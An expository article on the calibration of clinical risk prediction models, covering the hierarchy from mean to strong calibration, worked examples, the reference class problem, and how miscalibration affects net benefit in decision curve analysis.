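# Strong calibration and the measurement of miscalibration in risk prediction models

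## Risk models and the weaker levels of calibration

A risk prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns a person's characteristics into the probability of an event. In medicine, the event may be already present, such as cancer in a tumour before surgery, or in the future, such as a heart attack within ten years. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the event happens. Strong calibration, the most demanding form, requires the probability to be right for every combination of the characteristics that the model uses, but researchers who call a model "well calibrated" usually mean a weaker form.

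### Predicted risk and true risk

A covariate pattern x is a particular combination of values of the model's predictors. The predicted risk p̂(x) is the probability of the event that the model assigns to a person with pattern x. The true risk p\*(x) is the event rate among everyone in the population with that pattern. True risk therefore depends on which predictors the model uses. If a model uses only age and sex, the true risk of a 60-year-old woman is the event rate among all 60-year-old women, smokers and non-smokers together.

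Many medical models are logistic regressions. The model multiplies each predictor value by a coefficient and adds up the results, and the total (the linear predictor) is the logarithm of the odds of the event:

logit(p̂) = log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

Other models use boosted trees or neural networks, but their output is a probability too, and the same checks apply.

A model can rank patients well but give them inaccurate probabilities. Statisticians call the ranking ability discrimination and usually measure it by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour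 is malignant. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then have a predicted risk below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

Real models differ in this way too. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a validation of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

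Calibration also figured in a recent change of risk equations in the United States. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise the 2026 American guideline on blood lipids, which replaces the older Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT. According to the guideline extract in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), the two rank patients about equally well, but PREVENT's risk estimates are more accurate and tend to be 40% to 50% lower for the same patient. Because the guideline ties statin treatment to absolute risk, it also had to lower the treatment thresholds. It now recommends statins from a ten-year risk of 5% and calls them reasonable from 3%. The cohort study *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* confirmed that the older equations overestimate risk overall, but among patients who took no statins, PREVENT's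 estimates were too low and the older equations were closer to the observed rate. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin wants to know the patient's risk without treatment, so calibration among untreated patients matters a good deal.

This is one reason modellers fit a model on a development sample and check it on a separate validation sample. Internal validation uses people from the same population as the development sample, with techniques such as cross-validation to keep the fitting and checking apart. External validation uses people from another place, period or setting. A model that is too flexible for the amount of data fits chance patterns in the development sample (overfitting), which becomes apparent only in new patients. Event rates also differ between hospitals and change over the years.

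### The hierarchy

*A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) sorts the meanings of calibration into four levels, each of which implies the ones below it. Mean calibration, or calibration-in-the-large, requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions be neither too extreme nor too modest, as expressed by a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1. Moderate calibration requires the event rate among people with the same predicted risk to equal that risk. Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to equal the true risk for every covariate pattern.

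### Mean calibration

To check mean calibration, one compares the observed event rate with the average predicted risk. In the external validation of ADNEX that Van Calster and colleagues use as a case study, 434 of 894 women (49%) had a malignant tumour. The ratio of observed to expected events, where the expected number is the sum of all predicted risks, was 1.23, so the predicted risks averaged only about 40%.

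A model can be calibrated in the mean and still give every patient the wrong risk. Suppose a population consists of four equal groups, A, B, C and D, with true risks of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The overall event rate is 40%, so a model that predicts 40% for everyone is perfectly calibrated in the mean, even though it doesn't distinguish between patients. A model that reverses the order of the risks, predicting 70% for A, 50% for B, 30% for C and 10% for D, is also calibrated in the mean.

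### Weak calibration

Weak calibration looks at the spread of the predictions as well as their average. The validator fits a new logistic regression to the validation sample, with the model's own prediction as the only predictor:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(p̂)

Here Y is 1 for people with the event and 0 for the others, and b is the calibration slope, which stretches or shrinks the predictions on the log-odds scale. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Halving the log odds gives odds of 3 to 1, so the fitted event rate for these people is 75%. For a predicted risk of 10%, it is 25%. A slope below 1, the usual sign of overfitting, means that predictions are too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. A slope above 1 means that predictions are too close to the average.

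The calibration intercept comes from a second fit, in which the slope is fixed at 1 (in the jargon, logit(p̂) enters as an "offset"):

logit P(Y = 1) = c + logit(p̂)

The model overestimates risk on average if c is negative and underestimates it if c is positive. ADNEX had a c of 0.81 in the validation above. Since e^0.81 is about 2.25, the fit multiplies everyone's odds by 2.25, and a woman's predicted risk of 10% becomes 20%. Doctors often use 10% as the threshold for advanced surgery. The slope was 0.93, so the spread of the predicted risks was about right, but they were too low on average.

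The intercepts c and a are easy to confuse. According to the documentation of CalibrationCurves, an R package, an older R function reports a as the intercept, whereas the package reports c. The number a is only the amount added after the log odds have been multiplied by b. If predicted risks cluster around 2% and the slope is 0.5, then a has to be about −1.9 just to keep the average risk near 2%, and a reader who mistook that for c would conclude that the model grossly overestimates risk. When b is exactly 1, a and c are equal, so the definition of weak calibration is the same with either intercept.

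Both kinds of error can occur together. Van Calster and colleagues describe a logistic model for obstructed coronary arteries, developed on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres and validated on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. In the validation, the calibration intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme. They were too high even though the disease was more common among the Innsbruck patients (44%) than in the development sample (31%).

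Small development samples produce low slopes even when the model has the correct form. Van Calster and colleagues simulated this case with four predictors, each with three values, that determined the risk. A model fitted on 100 patients had a slope of 0.80 and an intercept of −0.28 when checked on 10,000 new patients, while one fitted on 10,000 had a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of −0.04. These are single random draws, so the exact values mean little. In *Towards reliable predictive analytics*, De Cock Campo (2023) extended the slope and intercept to outcomes such as counts and tried them on boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. An ensemble of 5,000 deep trees had a slope below 1, and one of 200 very shallow trees had a slope above 1. The version tuned by cross-validation had a slope close to 1.

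On its own development data, however, a logistic regression passes the check automatically, provided that the modeller fitted it by maximum likelihood, the standard method. The reason is in the equations that the method solves. Maximum likelihood picks the coefficients for which the prediction errors add up to zero, and for which they also add up to zero after weighting by any one of the predictors:

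Σ(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ) = 0 and Σ(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)xᵢⱼ = 0 for every predictor j

The linear predictor is itself a weighted sum of a constant and the predictors. Multiply each equation by its coefficient, add them all up, and the result is

Σ(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ) · logit(p̂ᵢ) = 0

But this equation and the first one are together the condition for a = 0 and b = 1 to be the best fit of the recalibration model, and the argument holds even if the risk model is wrong. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) therefore treats weak calibration on the development data as true by definition for such models. Weak calibration is informative only when it is checked on data from other people, or when cross-validation or a similar method separates fitting from checking.

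### Moderate calibration

The recalibration model can draw only one family of curves. Moderate calibration drops that restriction. Define the calibration curve

g(p) = E(Y | p̂ = p)

that is, the event rate among people whose predicted risk is p. The model is moderately calibrated if g(p) = p for every p that it gives out, so that among people with a predicted risk of 25%, one in four has the event. Plotted against p, the curve then lies on the diagonal. In a finite sample few people share exactly the same predicted risk, so analysts estimate the curve by grouping people with similar predictions or by smoothing.

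Two examples by Van Calster and colleagues show how a model can be weakly but not moderately calibrated. In Example 6, one predictor was a continuous measurement with a long right tail, like many blood markers. The risk depended on its logarithm, but the fitted model used the raw value. In Example 7, two predictors had a strong interaction, meaning that the effect of one depended on the value of the other, and the fitted model left the interaction out. For each example, they simulated 10,000 patients and plotted calibration on the development data, where the intercept had to be 0 and the slope 1. The flexible curve bent away from the diagonal in both cases.

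A small calculation makes the mechanism visible. Let two risk factors each occur in half of the population, independently, and let the event rate be 20% unless a person has both, in which case it is 80%. A logistic regression without an interaction term, fitted by maximum likelihood to a very large sample, gives the following:

| Risk factors present | Share of people | Event rate | Predicted risk |
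|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| Exactly one | 50% | 20% | 31% |
| Both | 25% | 80% | 69% |

Every prediction is off by about 11 percentage points. The model underestimates at both ends and overestimates in the middle, and since the middle group is as large as the other two together, the errors cancel in both of the sums that determine a and b. A validator who checked only the intercept and slope would find their ideal values, 0 and 1.

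A moderately calibrated model can still be crude. In the four-group example, a model that does not distinguish A from B or C from D might give 20% to everyone in A and B and 60% to everyone in C and D. Its calibration curve is perfect, although nobody's predicted risk equals their true risk. The model that gives everyone 40% is also moderately calibrated, because the overall event rate is 40%. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (Gatti, 2026) makes the same point with three groups whose true averages are 2, 6 and 10. The first group is half of the population and the others are a quarter each, so a model that predicts 5 for everyone is moderately calibrated, and so is one that predicts 2 for the first group and 8 for the rest.

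### The same words in other papers

The names of the levels are not standard. Gatti, who writes about insurance pricing, uses "strong calibration" as Van Calster and colleagues do, but calls the moderate level "auto-calibration". Gatti also lists "mean-calibration" as one synonym for the moderate level, although in the medical hierarchy mean calibration is the lowest level.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, use "moderate" for calibration within a few subgroups chosen in advance, such as those defined by sex or race, and "strong" for calibration in all possible subgroups. Only their use of "strong" matches the medical one. The model that gives 20% to groups A and B has a perfect calibration curve but fails their moderate calibration if A is one of the chosen subgroups. Conversely, a model can have the right average among men and among women while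 its predictions are too extreme within each sex.

In machine learning, "strong calibration" can mean a weaker condition than it does in medicine. When there are more than two possible outcomes, such as grades of tumour, the prediction is a list of probabilities, and many papers check only the highest one. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, require the whole list to be calibrated. Among all cases with the prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), for example, the three classes should occur in those proportions. They call this "calibration in the strong sense". The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) adopts the phrase, and *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) still uses it. But the condition groups cases by their prediction and ignores how their characteristics differ. A model that always predicts the overall proportion of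 each tumour grade therefore satisfies it, as Widmann and colleagues observe of calibrated models. With only two outcomes, the predicted risk determines the whole list, so this "strong calibration" is the same as moderate calibration in medicine.

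## What strong calibration requires

A risk model is strongly calibrated if

p̂(x) = p\*(x) for every covariate pattern x

That is, the predicted risk has to equal the true risk everywhere, and a single wrong pattern is enough to fail.

Dudbridge (2020), in *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes*, sets this condition beside the moderate one. For a single outcome the two are:

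- strong: E(Y | x) = p̂(x) for every x
- moderate: E(Y | p̂ = p) = p for every p

The strong condition concerns people with the same characteristics, the moderate condition people with the same prediction. As Dudbridge points out, the two can differ when many covariate patterns share one prediction, which happens easily in a score that adds up contributions from many predictors. (Dudbridge's own name for the moderate condition is "weak calibration", which in the medical hierarchy means something else.)

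Interest in such fine detail is fairly new. According to *Validation of clinical prediction models* (Stevens and Poppe, 2019), earlier papers defined calibration only as agreement between predictions and outcomes on average, while later definitions required agreement in ever smaller subgroups, down to individuals.

### How the levels are connected

Strong calibration implies moderate calibration. Among people whose predicted risk is p, the event rate is the average of their true risks. Under strong calibration, each of those true risks equals p, so the event rate is also p.

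Moderate calibration in turn implies weak calibration. If the event rate at every predicted risk equals that risk, then the recalibration model logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(p̂) describes the population exactly with a = 0 and b = 1, and the estimates of a and b approach those values as the sample grows. The predictions must vary, because estimating a slope requires at least two different values. When a = 0 and b = 1 are the best fit, the prediction errors add up to zero, which is mean calibration.

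Meeting a weaker level of calibration does not imply meeting a stronger one. A model's average predicted risk can be correct even if the model gives higher risks to patients who are less likely to have the event. A logistic regression that omits an interaction can have a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 while every prediction is off by 11 percentage points. The slope alone implies even less. Stevens and Poppe added 30 mm Hg to every prediction from an equation that estimates the difference between a patient's blood pressure at the clinic and at home. The altered equation overestimated the difference in every patient, but the slope stayed at 1.015. They also reviewed 33 validation papers from 2016 and 2017, and 17 of them reported the slope as their only measure of calibration.

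The four equal groups A, B, C and D show why the gap between moderate and strong calibration is harder to see. Suppose a score predicts some event by adding up points for risk factors. Everyone in A has high blood pressure and everyone in B smokes, each of which adds one point. Everyone in C has high blood pressure and diabetes, and everyone in D smokes and has diabetes, which adds several points more.

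| Group | Risk factors | True risk | Predicted risk | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High blood pressure | 10% | 20% | +10 |
| B | Smoking | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| C | High blood pressure, diabetes | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| D | Smoking, diabetes | 70% | 60% | −10 |

These predictions have a perfect calibration curve, so their intercept is 0, their slope is 1, and their average equals the event rate of 40%. But every patient's prediction is wrong by 10 percentage points, and people in A are told a risk twice their true one.

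A validator who has only the predictions and the outcomes cannot detect the error, however many patients the data include. Patients with a predicted risk of 20% have an event rate of 20%, and those with a predicted risk of 60% have an event rate of 60%. To find the error, the validator also needs the patients' risk factors and has to compare smokers with non-smokers.

### Three simulated models

Van Calster and colleagues illustrated the difference in 2016 with the simulation they also used to show the effect of small development samples. Its four predictors each took the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, giving 81 possible covariate patterns. The log odds were a weighted sum of the four predictors, with weights of 0.21, 0.37, 0.64 and 0.77. For each model, they drew the calibration curve and added a point for every pattern, showing its predicted risk against its observed event rate.

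In Example 5, they fitted a model of the correct form to 10 million patients and validated it on 10 million others. The curve and all 81 points lay on the diagonal, so this model was strongly calibrated.

Example 8 used the same validation data, but two of the model's weights were too large and two were too small. The curve still followed the diagonal, while the points scattered around it because different predictors can give patients the same total. True risk was below the prediction for patients whose total came mainly from the overweighted predictors, and above it for those whose total came mainly from the underweighted ones. These errors averaged out at each level of predicted risk.

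In Example 9, which comes from earlier work by the statistician Werner Vach, the errors in the weights did not balance. The predictions were too extreme, the calibration curve deviated from the diagonal, and the points scattered around the curve.

Recalibration routinely produces the same situation as the chosen weights in Example 8. It replaces each predicted risk with the event rate observed at that risk, which brings the curve of a model like the one in Example 9 back to the diagonal. Two patients with the same prediction before recalibration still have the same prediction afterwards, however much their true risks differ, so the scatter remains.

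### Which predictors, and whose risk

Strong calibration depends on which predictors a model uses, because true risk does. A second model for groups A to D might use only diabetes as a predictor and give a risk of 20% to people without it and 60% to people with it, as the points score does. This model would be strongly calibrated, because it has only two covariate patterns and their event rates are 20% and 60%. The points score is not strongly calibrated, because it uses smoking and blood pressure but gives smokers too low a risk.

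Van Calster and colleagues state that a model can be strongly calibrated even if patients with the same covariate pattern have different event rates when divided by a variable outside the model. Even a model with no predictors that assigns everyone a 40% risk is strongly calibrated if the overall event rate is 40%. Strong calibration therefore does not make a model informative, and it is easier to achieve with few predictors than with many.

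It also follows that a person has more than one correct risk. For someone in group A, the strongly calibrated risk is 40% with no predictors. A model that uses only whether the person smokes or has high blood pressure groups A with C and gives a risk of 30%. One that uses only diabetes gives 20%, and one that uses all the predictors gives 10%. Each figure is the true event rate of a group the person belongs to.

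Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) traces it to the logician John Venn, who observed in 1866 that every individual has "an indefinite number of properties" and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The mathematician Richard von Mises later called it "total nonsense" to designate any one value as an individual's risk.

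Stern gives an example with six patients, three of whom will have an event. They are to be split into a high-risk group with two events among three patients and a low-risk group with one event among three. There are nine ways to do this, because there are three ways to choose the two patients with events for the high-risk group and three ways to choose the patient without an event who joins them. All nine splits have the same calibration and discrimination, but no patient is in the same group in all of them. Each patient with an event is in the high-risk group in six of the nine splits, and each patient without an event is in it in three.

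Real models disagree to a similar degree. Stern's main evidence is a 1995 study in which Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models of death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II, to the same 11,320 patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their predictions differed by only 1 percentage point on average, but the standard deviation of the difference across patients was 17 points. The two predictions were between 10 and 20 points apart for 19.1% of patients and more than 20 points apart for another 19.8%. APACHE II uses 12 risk factors and MPM II uses 13, but they share only three: coma, creatinine and blood oxygen. Stern also cites a comparison of four models of death after a heart attack in 40,830 patients, in which models of similar validity also agreed poorly.

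These comparisons don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the reference class problem. Two strongly calibrated models with different predictors would disagree about individuals, as the figures for group A do. But so would two models that are right only on average, or two fitted to too little data. The intensive care models could be giving correct risks for different reference classes or wrong risks for their own, and a scatterplot of one model's predictions against the other's can't show which.

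Stern's practical advice holds either way. A doctor should speak of the probability of a heart attack "given the Framingham risk factors" (those in a widely used heart-risk model), not simply of the patient's probability. Stern adds that a model with more risk factors may discriminate better, but its estimate is no more the "true" risk than a simpler model's. That is right by definition, but a patient in group A still has good reason to prefer the 10% figure, because it takes more of their circumstances into account.

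### Four obstacles

Van Calster and colleagues give four reasons why strong calibration is unattainable. Missing predictors are not among them, because strong calibration is relative to the model's predictors.

One obstacle to strong calibration is that nobody knows the correct form of the model, although logistic regression is often a sensible approximation. A true model "may not even exist". Each covariate pattern has an event rate, but there may be no compact formula that reproduces all of these rates.

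Even with the right form, the modeller has to estimate the coefficients from a finite sample. The simulated model with a slope of 0.80, fitted to 100 patients, had the correct form. With 56 events for four coefficients, it also met the common rule of thumb of ten events per coefficient. Its estimates were −0.12, 0.74, 0.23 and 0.59, against true values of 0.21, 0.37, 0.64 and 0.77, so the first had the wrong sign. For a patient with the value 1 on the second predictor and −1 on the other three, the true coefficients give a risk of 22%, while the fitted ones, with an intercept of 0.24, give 57%.

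Methods such as ridge regression and the lasso reduce this problem by pulling the coefficients towards zero. Statisticians accept some bias in the individual coefficients to get better predictions overall.

A third difficulty is that the model must include every curved effect and every interaction, each in the correct form. With a few categorical predictors, a model could include all possible interactions, which amounts to estimating a separate risk for each combination of predictor values. Four predictors with three values each would need 81 estimates, and ten yes-or-no predictors would need 1,024. With continuous predictors such as age or a blood marker, the combinations cannot all be listed.

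Cutting continuous predictors into categories makes the number of covariate patterns finite and strong calibration easier to achieve, but it discards information. If a model records only whether a patient is over 65, patients aged 40 and 64 whose other predictors match share a covariate pattern, and the model need only be right about them on average. Van Calster and colleagues warn against categorizing predictors in a "naïve attempt to achieve strong calibration".

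The last obstacle is measurement error in the predictors, which biases the coefficients and may vary from place to place. In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues mention blood markers whose values depend on the assay kit, and ultrasound readings of a tumour's blood supply that differ between observers and even for the same observer. This seems a weaker objection than the others if the model is used in only one setting. The true risk can be defined as the event rate among people with a given recorded value, errors included, and a model can in principle match that rate. The objection is stronger when the model is used in a hospital with a different assay, because the same recorded value then comes from different kinds of patients.

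Van Calster and colleagues conclude that the true model could be found only "in utopia", with an infinitely large dataset. They quote Vach, who in a 2013 book called the hope of finding such a model with statistics "just a great wish".

### Why one cannot simply check every pattern

A model might still come close to strong calibration, which could be checked by plotting every covariate pattern, as the simulations did. This hardly ever works with real data, because too few patients share each pattern. When Van Calster and colleagues validated a model on 100 simulated patients, the patients were spread over 81 possible patterns. Many patterns contained only one patient, so their observed event rate could only be 0% or 100%. If a predictor is continuous, there may be as many patterns as patients, and then every observed rate is 0% or 100%.

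Estimates of event rates become more precise only slowly as the sample grows. Estimating the rate for one pattern to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 patients when the rate is near 50%. Doing this for 81 equally common patterns takes about 31,000 patients.

In the simulation with only 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for validation, the slope was 1.00, but the points for the patterns still lay off the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues attribute this to sample size. The model's published coefficients were so close to the true values that no prediction can have been wrong by much more than 3 percentage points. But each pattern had only about 123 patients in the validation sample, and chance alone typically moves an event rate in a group of that size by 4 or 5 points. Most of the scatter was therefore chance variation in the validation sample, and a perfect model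 would have shown much the same scatter.

The usual compromise is to group patients by one or a few predictors, such as sex or age band, and compare the average prediction with the event rate in each group. An analyst who chooses the wrong predictor can miss the miscalibration. In the four-group example, comparing smokers with non-smokers would reveal the error, but grouping patients by diabetes would not. Van Calster and colleagues call this approach insightful, but each further division makes the groups smaller and their event rates less reliable.

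### Should modellers aim for it?

Van Calster and colleagues accept a clinical argument for strong calibration that they attribute to Vach's 2013 work. If a model is moderately calibrated, about 70 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 70% have the event. But a patient who asks what happens to "people like me" is usually thinking of people of the same age and in the same condition, and their rate may be quite different.

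Pepe and Janes (2011), in *Reporting standards are needed for evaluations of risk reclassification*, treat a condition of this kind as a precondition for other analyses. They discuss studies that add a new marker to a model and count how many patients move to a different risk category. These counts are meaningful only if the predicted risks are right, so Pepe and Janes require event rates in subgroups defined by the model's predictors to be close to the predicted values. If they are not, they consider the model invalid for calculating risk from those predictors. According to a review they discuss, almost half of the papers with such analyses did not report on calibration at all. Their condition is less strict than exact equality because event rates need only be close to the predictions, and they refer to subgroups without requiring every predictor pattern to meet it.

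Feng and colleagues also argue for strong calibration on grounds of fairness. Developers typically train machine-learning models for good average performance, which can leave large errors in small groups, particularly those defined by several characteristics, such as race and gender. Checking a short list of groups will miss any that nobody thought to include. A strongly calibrated model has the right average risk in every group that its predictors can define, because averaging correct risks gives a correct average.

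Van Calster and colleagues wrote in 2016 that "in principle" one should aim for strong calibration, and that it would lead to better decisions on average. But they warned that a modeller who tries to get every covariate pattern right will add interactions and curves until the model is overfitted. They recommended aiming for moderate calibration with fairly simple models, which are also easier to understand and use. They also proved that moderate calibration is enough to keep a model's net benefit from falling below that of treating everyone or no one. In 2019 they wrote more bluntly that perfect calibration is utopian and that "we should not aim for that".

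None of the nine examples in the 2016 paper shows a modeller overreaching in this way. The overfitted model with 100 patients had the correct form and only four predictors. The argument rests on general knowledge about overfitting, and a calculation with the four groups shows how it works and when it fails. A modeller with n patients from each group can either estimate four separate risks or pool A with B and C with D and estimate two. The pooled model is wrong by 10 percentage points even with unlimited data, but each of its estimates uses twice as many patients. With n = 5, the typical error (the root of the average squared difference from the true risk) is about 17 points for the pooled model and 19 for the detailed one. With n = 50, it is about 11 points for the pooled model and 6 for the detailed one. The errors are equal at just under 10 patients per group.

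So whether the more ambitious model is a mistake depends on how much data there is. With many predictors, it may need a large sample to match the simpler model. In 2016, Van Calster and colleagues advised modellers to examine non-linear effects and, to a lesser degree, interactions, in balance with the sample size. In 2019, they warned that models that are too simple can also backfire. For some small datasets, they considered it reasonable not to develop a model at all.

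The calculation also suggests that the objection applies more to a way of building models than to the standard itself. An overfitted model is further from the true risks than a simpler one, so anyone who could measure the distance between p̂(x) and p\*(x) in new patients would prefer the simpler model too. In their later guidance on predictive AI, Van Calster and colleagues still call strong calibration "practically unachievable", but they use it to define a "proper" performance measure as one on which no model can, in expectation, score better than a strongly calibrated model, whose probabilities are correct. They also point to machine-learning research that tries to quantify the gap between moderate and strong calibration, known as grouping loss.

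Feng and colleagues argue that one can find evidence against strong calibration even if, as critics complain, nobody can verify it. They test whether |p̂(x) − p\*(x)| is greater than a tolerance δ for some people. This takes less data than identifying those people exactly or repairing the model. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and they acknowledge a theorem that no useful method can guarantee that probability for every covariate pattern. A test does not need such a guarantee, because it treats the model as "innocent until proven guilty". For the same reason, failing to find miscalibration is only weak evidence that the model is calibrated to within δ, especially in a small sample.

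The fairness argument also has a gap, because strong calibration by definition protects only groups that the model's predictors can distinguish. The model that uses only diabetes as a predictor is strongly calibrated but underestimates every smoker's risk by 10 points. If the omitted variable were ethnicity instead of smoking, the model would still be strongly calibrated but wrong for each ethnic group. As a compromise, the later guidance by Van Calster and colleagues recommends separate calibration plots for subgroups based on variables "that may or may not be used as predictors". These plots can reveal such errors if the data include the variable.

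## What better calibration is worth for decisions

Doctors often use a risk model by treating everyone whose predicted risk reaches a threshold t. An error in a predicted risk then changes a patient's treatment only if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of t. The value of better calibration therefore depends on t, and one can calculate that value.

### Net benefit

The choice of threshold depends on how bad the two possible errors are. Let B be the benefit of treating a person who has the event (or would have it without treatment), and H the harm of treating a person who does not. For someone with risk p, the expected benefit of treatment is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H. As *Decision curve analysis revisited* sets out, treatment is worthwhile if the benefit is larger, and the two are equal at the risk t for which

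t / (1 − t) = H / B

At a threshold of 50%, a missed case and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad. The usual ADNEX threshold of 10% means that the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of unnecessary advanced surgery, so surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, calculate that this ratio is about 12 for the 7.5% threshold in the 2013 American statin guideline. When the ADNEX researchers asked clinicians in several countries which thresholds were reasonable, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%.

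Net benefit uses this ratio to put both errors on one scale. Among n people, let TP be the number of treated people with the event (true positives) and FP the number of treated people without it (false positives). Then

NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is the number of true positives per person, minus a deduction for unnecessary treatment. At a 10% risk threshold, ADNEX classified 414 women with cancer and 164 women with benign tumours as high risk, out of 894. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have had a net benefit of 0.428, and treating nobody always has a net benefit of 0. Compared with surgery for everyone, ADNEX would have spared 296 women unnecessary surgery and missed 20 cancers. A 10% threshold treats one missed cancer as being as bad as nine unnecessary operations, so the benefit of avoiding those operations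 outweighs the harm of missing those cancers.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold t, with one curve for the model and one for each default strategy, treating everyone and treating no one. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in 2006 because discrimination and calibration do not directly measure clinical value and full decision analyses are too unwieldy for routine use. If a model's curve falls below either default's curve at some threshold, people with that threshold would do better to ignore the model, and the literature calls the model harmful at that threshold.

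### Why moderate calibration prevents harm

A moderately calibrated model is never harmful in this sense. The proof starts with the contribution of one treated person. If the person's true risk is p\*, treatment adds a true positive with probability p\* and a false positive with probability 1 − p\*, so the expected contribution to TP − FP · t/(1 − t) is

p\* − (1 − p\*) · t/(1 − t) = (p\* − t) / (1 − t)

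This is positive if the true risk is above the threshold and negative if it is below.

Now take all the people with the same predicted risk p. Their true risks may differ, but the average of those risks is the event rate g(p), so their average contribution is (g(p) − t)/(1 − t). Under moderate calibration g(p) = p, and the expected net benefit of the model is

NB(t) = (1/n) · Σ (p̂ᵢ − t)/(1 − t), summed over everyone with p̂ᵢ ≥ t

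This sum includes only people whose predicted risk is at least t, so none of its terms are negative and the model does at least as well as treating no one. Treating everyone would add the corresponding terms for people with p̂ᵢ < t, which are all negative, so the model also does at least as well as treating everyone.

Van Calster and colleagues published a proof of this in 2016. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model beats treating no one exactly when the event rate among the people it selects for treatment is above t, and beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the rest is below t. These conditions are much weaker than moderate calibration. If a model predicts 80% for half of the population and 20% for the other half, but the actual event rates are 90% and 10%, it is miscalibrated but does at least as well as both defaults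 at every threshold.

Weak calibration doesn't guarantee even these two conditions. The logistic regression that omits an interaction has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, but it predicts risks of 9%, 31% and 69% for people whose true risks are 20%, 20% and 80%. At a threshold of 15%, doctors who follow the model leave the first group untreated, although one in five of them will have the event. The model's net benefit is 0.221, compared with 0.235 for treating everyone. Treating everyone has a higher net benefit than the model at any threshold between 9% and 20%.

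### Which kinds of miscalibration do most damage

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, studied how much miscalibration reduces net benefit. They simulated 500,000 patients at a time with a single predictor, using event rates of 1%, 20% and 70% and AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.998. They calculated each patient's true risk and then distorted it, either by shifting all risks up or down on the log-odds scale or by stretching or compressing them.

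Miscalibration reduced net benefit but did not always make the model harmful. Models that overestimated risk could be harmful at thresholds above the event rate, and models that underestimated it could be harmful at thresholds below. Overfitted models, whose predictions are too extreme, could be harmful on both sides of the event rate, while underfitted models, whose predictions are too close to the average, were never harmful. The loss of net benefit was smaller when discrimination was better.

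Hoessly's two conditions explain the pattern. When the threshold t is above the event rate, the model has to beat treating no one. A model that overestimates risk leads to treating people whose true risk is below t, and if there are enough of them, the event rate among the treated also falls below t. When t is below the event rate, the model has to beat treating everyone, and one that underestimates risk leaves people untreated who should be treated. An underfitted model errs in the safer direction, because when it puts someone below a low threshold, that person's true risk is usually even lower.

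The set-up is simple enough to calculate exactly. The table uses an event rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.76. One miscalibrated model gives everyone odds that are 2.7 times too low, and the other too high by the same factor (one unit on the log-odds scale).

| Threshold | Better default | Correct risks | Risks too low | Risks too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 (treat everyone) | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.117 |
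| 20% | 0 (either) | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 0 (treat no one) | 0.014 | 0.004 | −0.041 |

Van Calster and Vickers also report that net benefit is less sensitive to miscalibration when the threshold is close to the event rate. This is true for overfitted and underfitted models, because their calibration curves cross the diagonal near the event rate, but it doesn't hold in general for a uniform shift. In the table, underestimating risk reduces net benefit by about 0.03 at a threshold of 20% and about 0.02 at 10%. The model is harmful only at 10%, because treating everyone has a high net benefit at that threshold, whereas at 20% treating everyone and treating no one both have a net benefit of 0.

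Their real examples follow the same pattern. They developed a model on 150 Norwegian patients to predict whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contain only benign tissue, in which case removing them brings no benefit. Among 315 patients in Indiana, the calibration slope was 0.53, and the model was harmful at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. Recalibration removed the harm, but they recalibrated and evaluated the model on the same patients, which makes the result look better than it should. In the British validation they also cite, NICE Framingham overestimated cardiovascular risk and was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher, a range that includes the traditional treatment threshold.

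For a single decision, only calibration around the treatment threshold t matters, because errors elsewhere don't change who receives treatment. Mishra and colleagues prove that if a model ranks people correctly by event rate, recalibration can raise its net benefit at t if and only if the model is miscalibrated at t.
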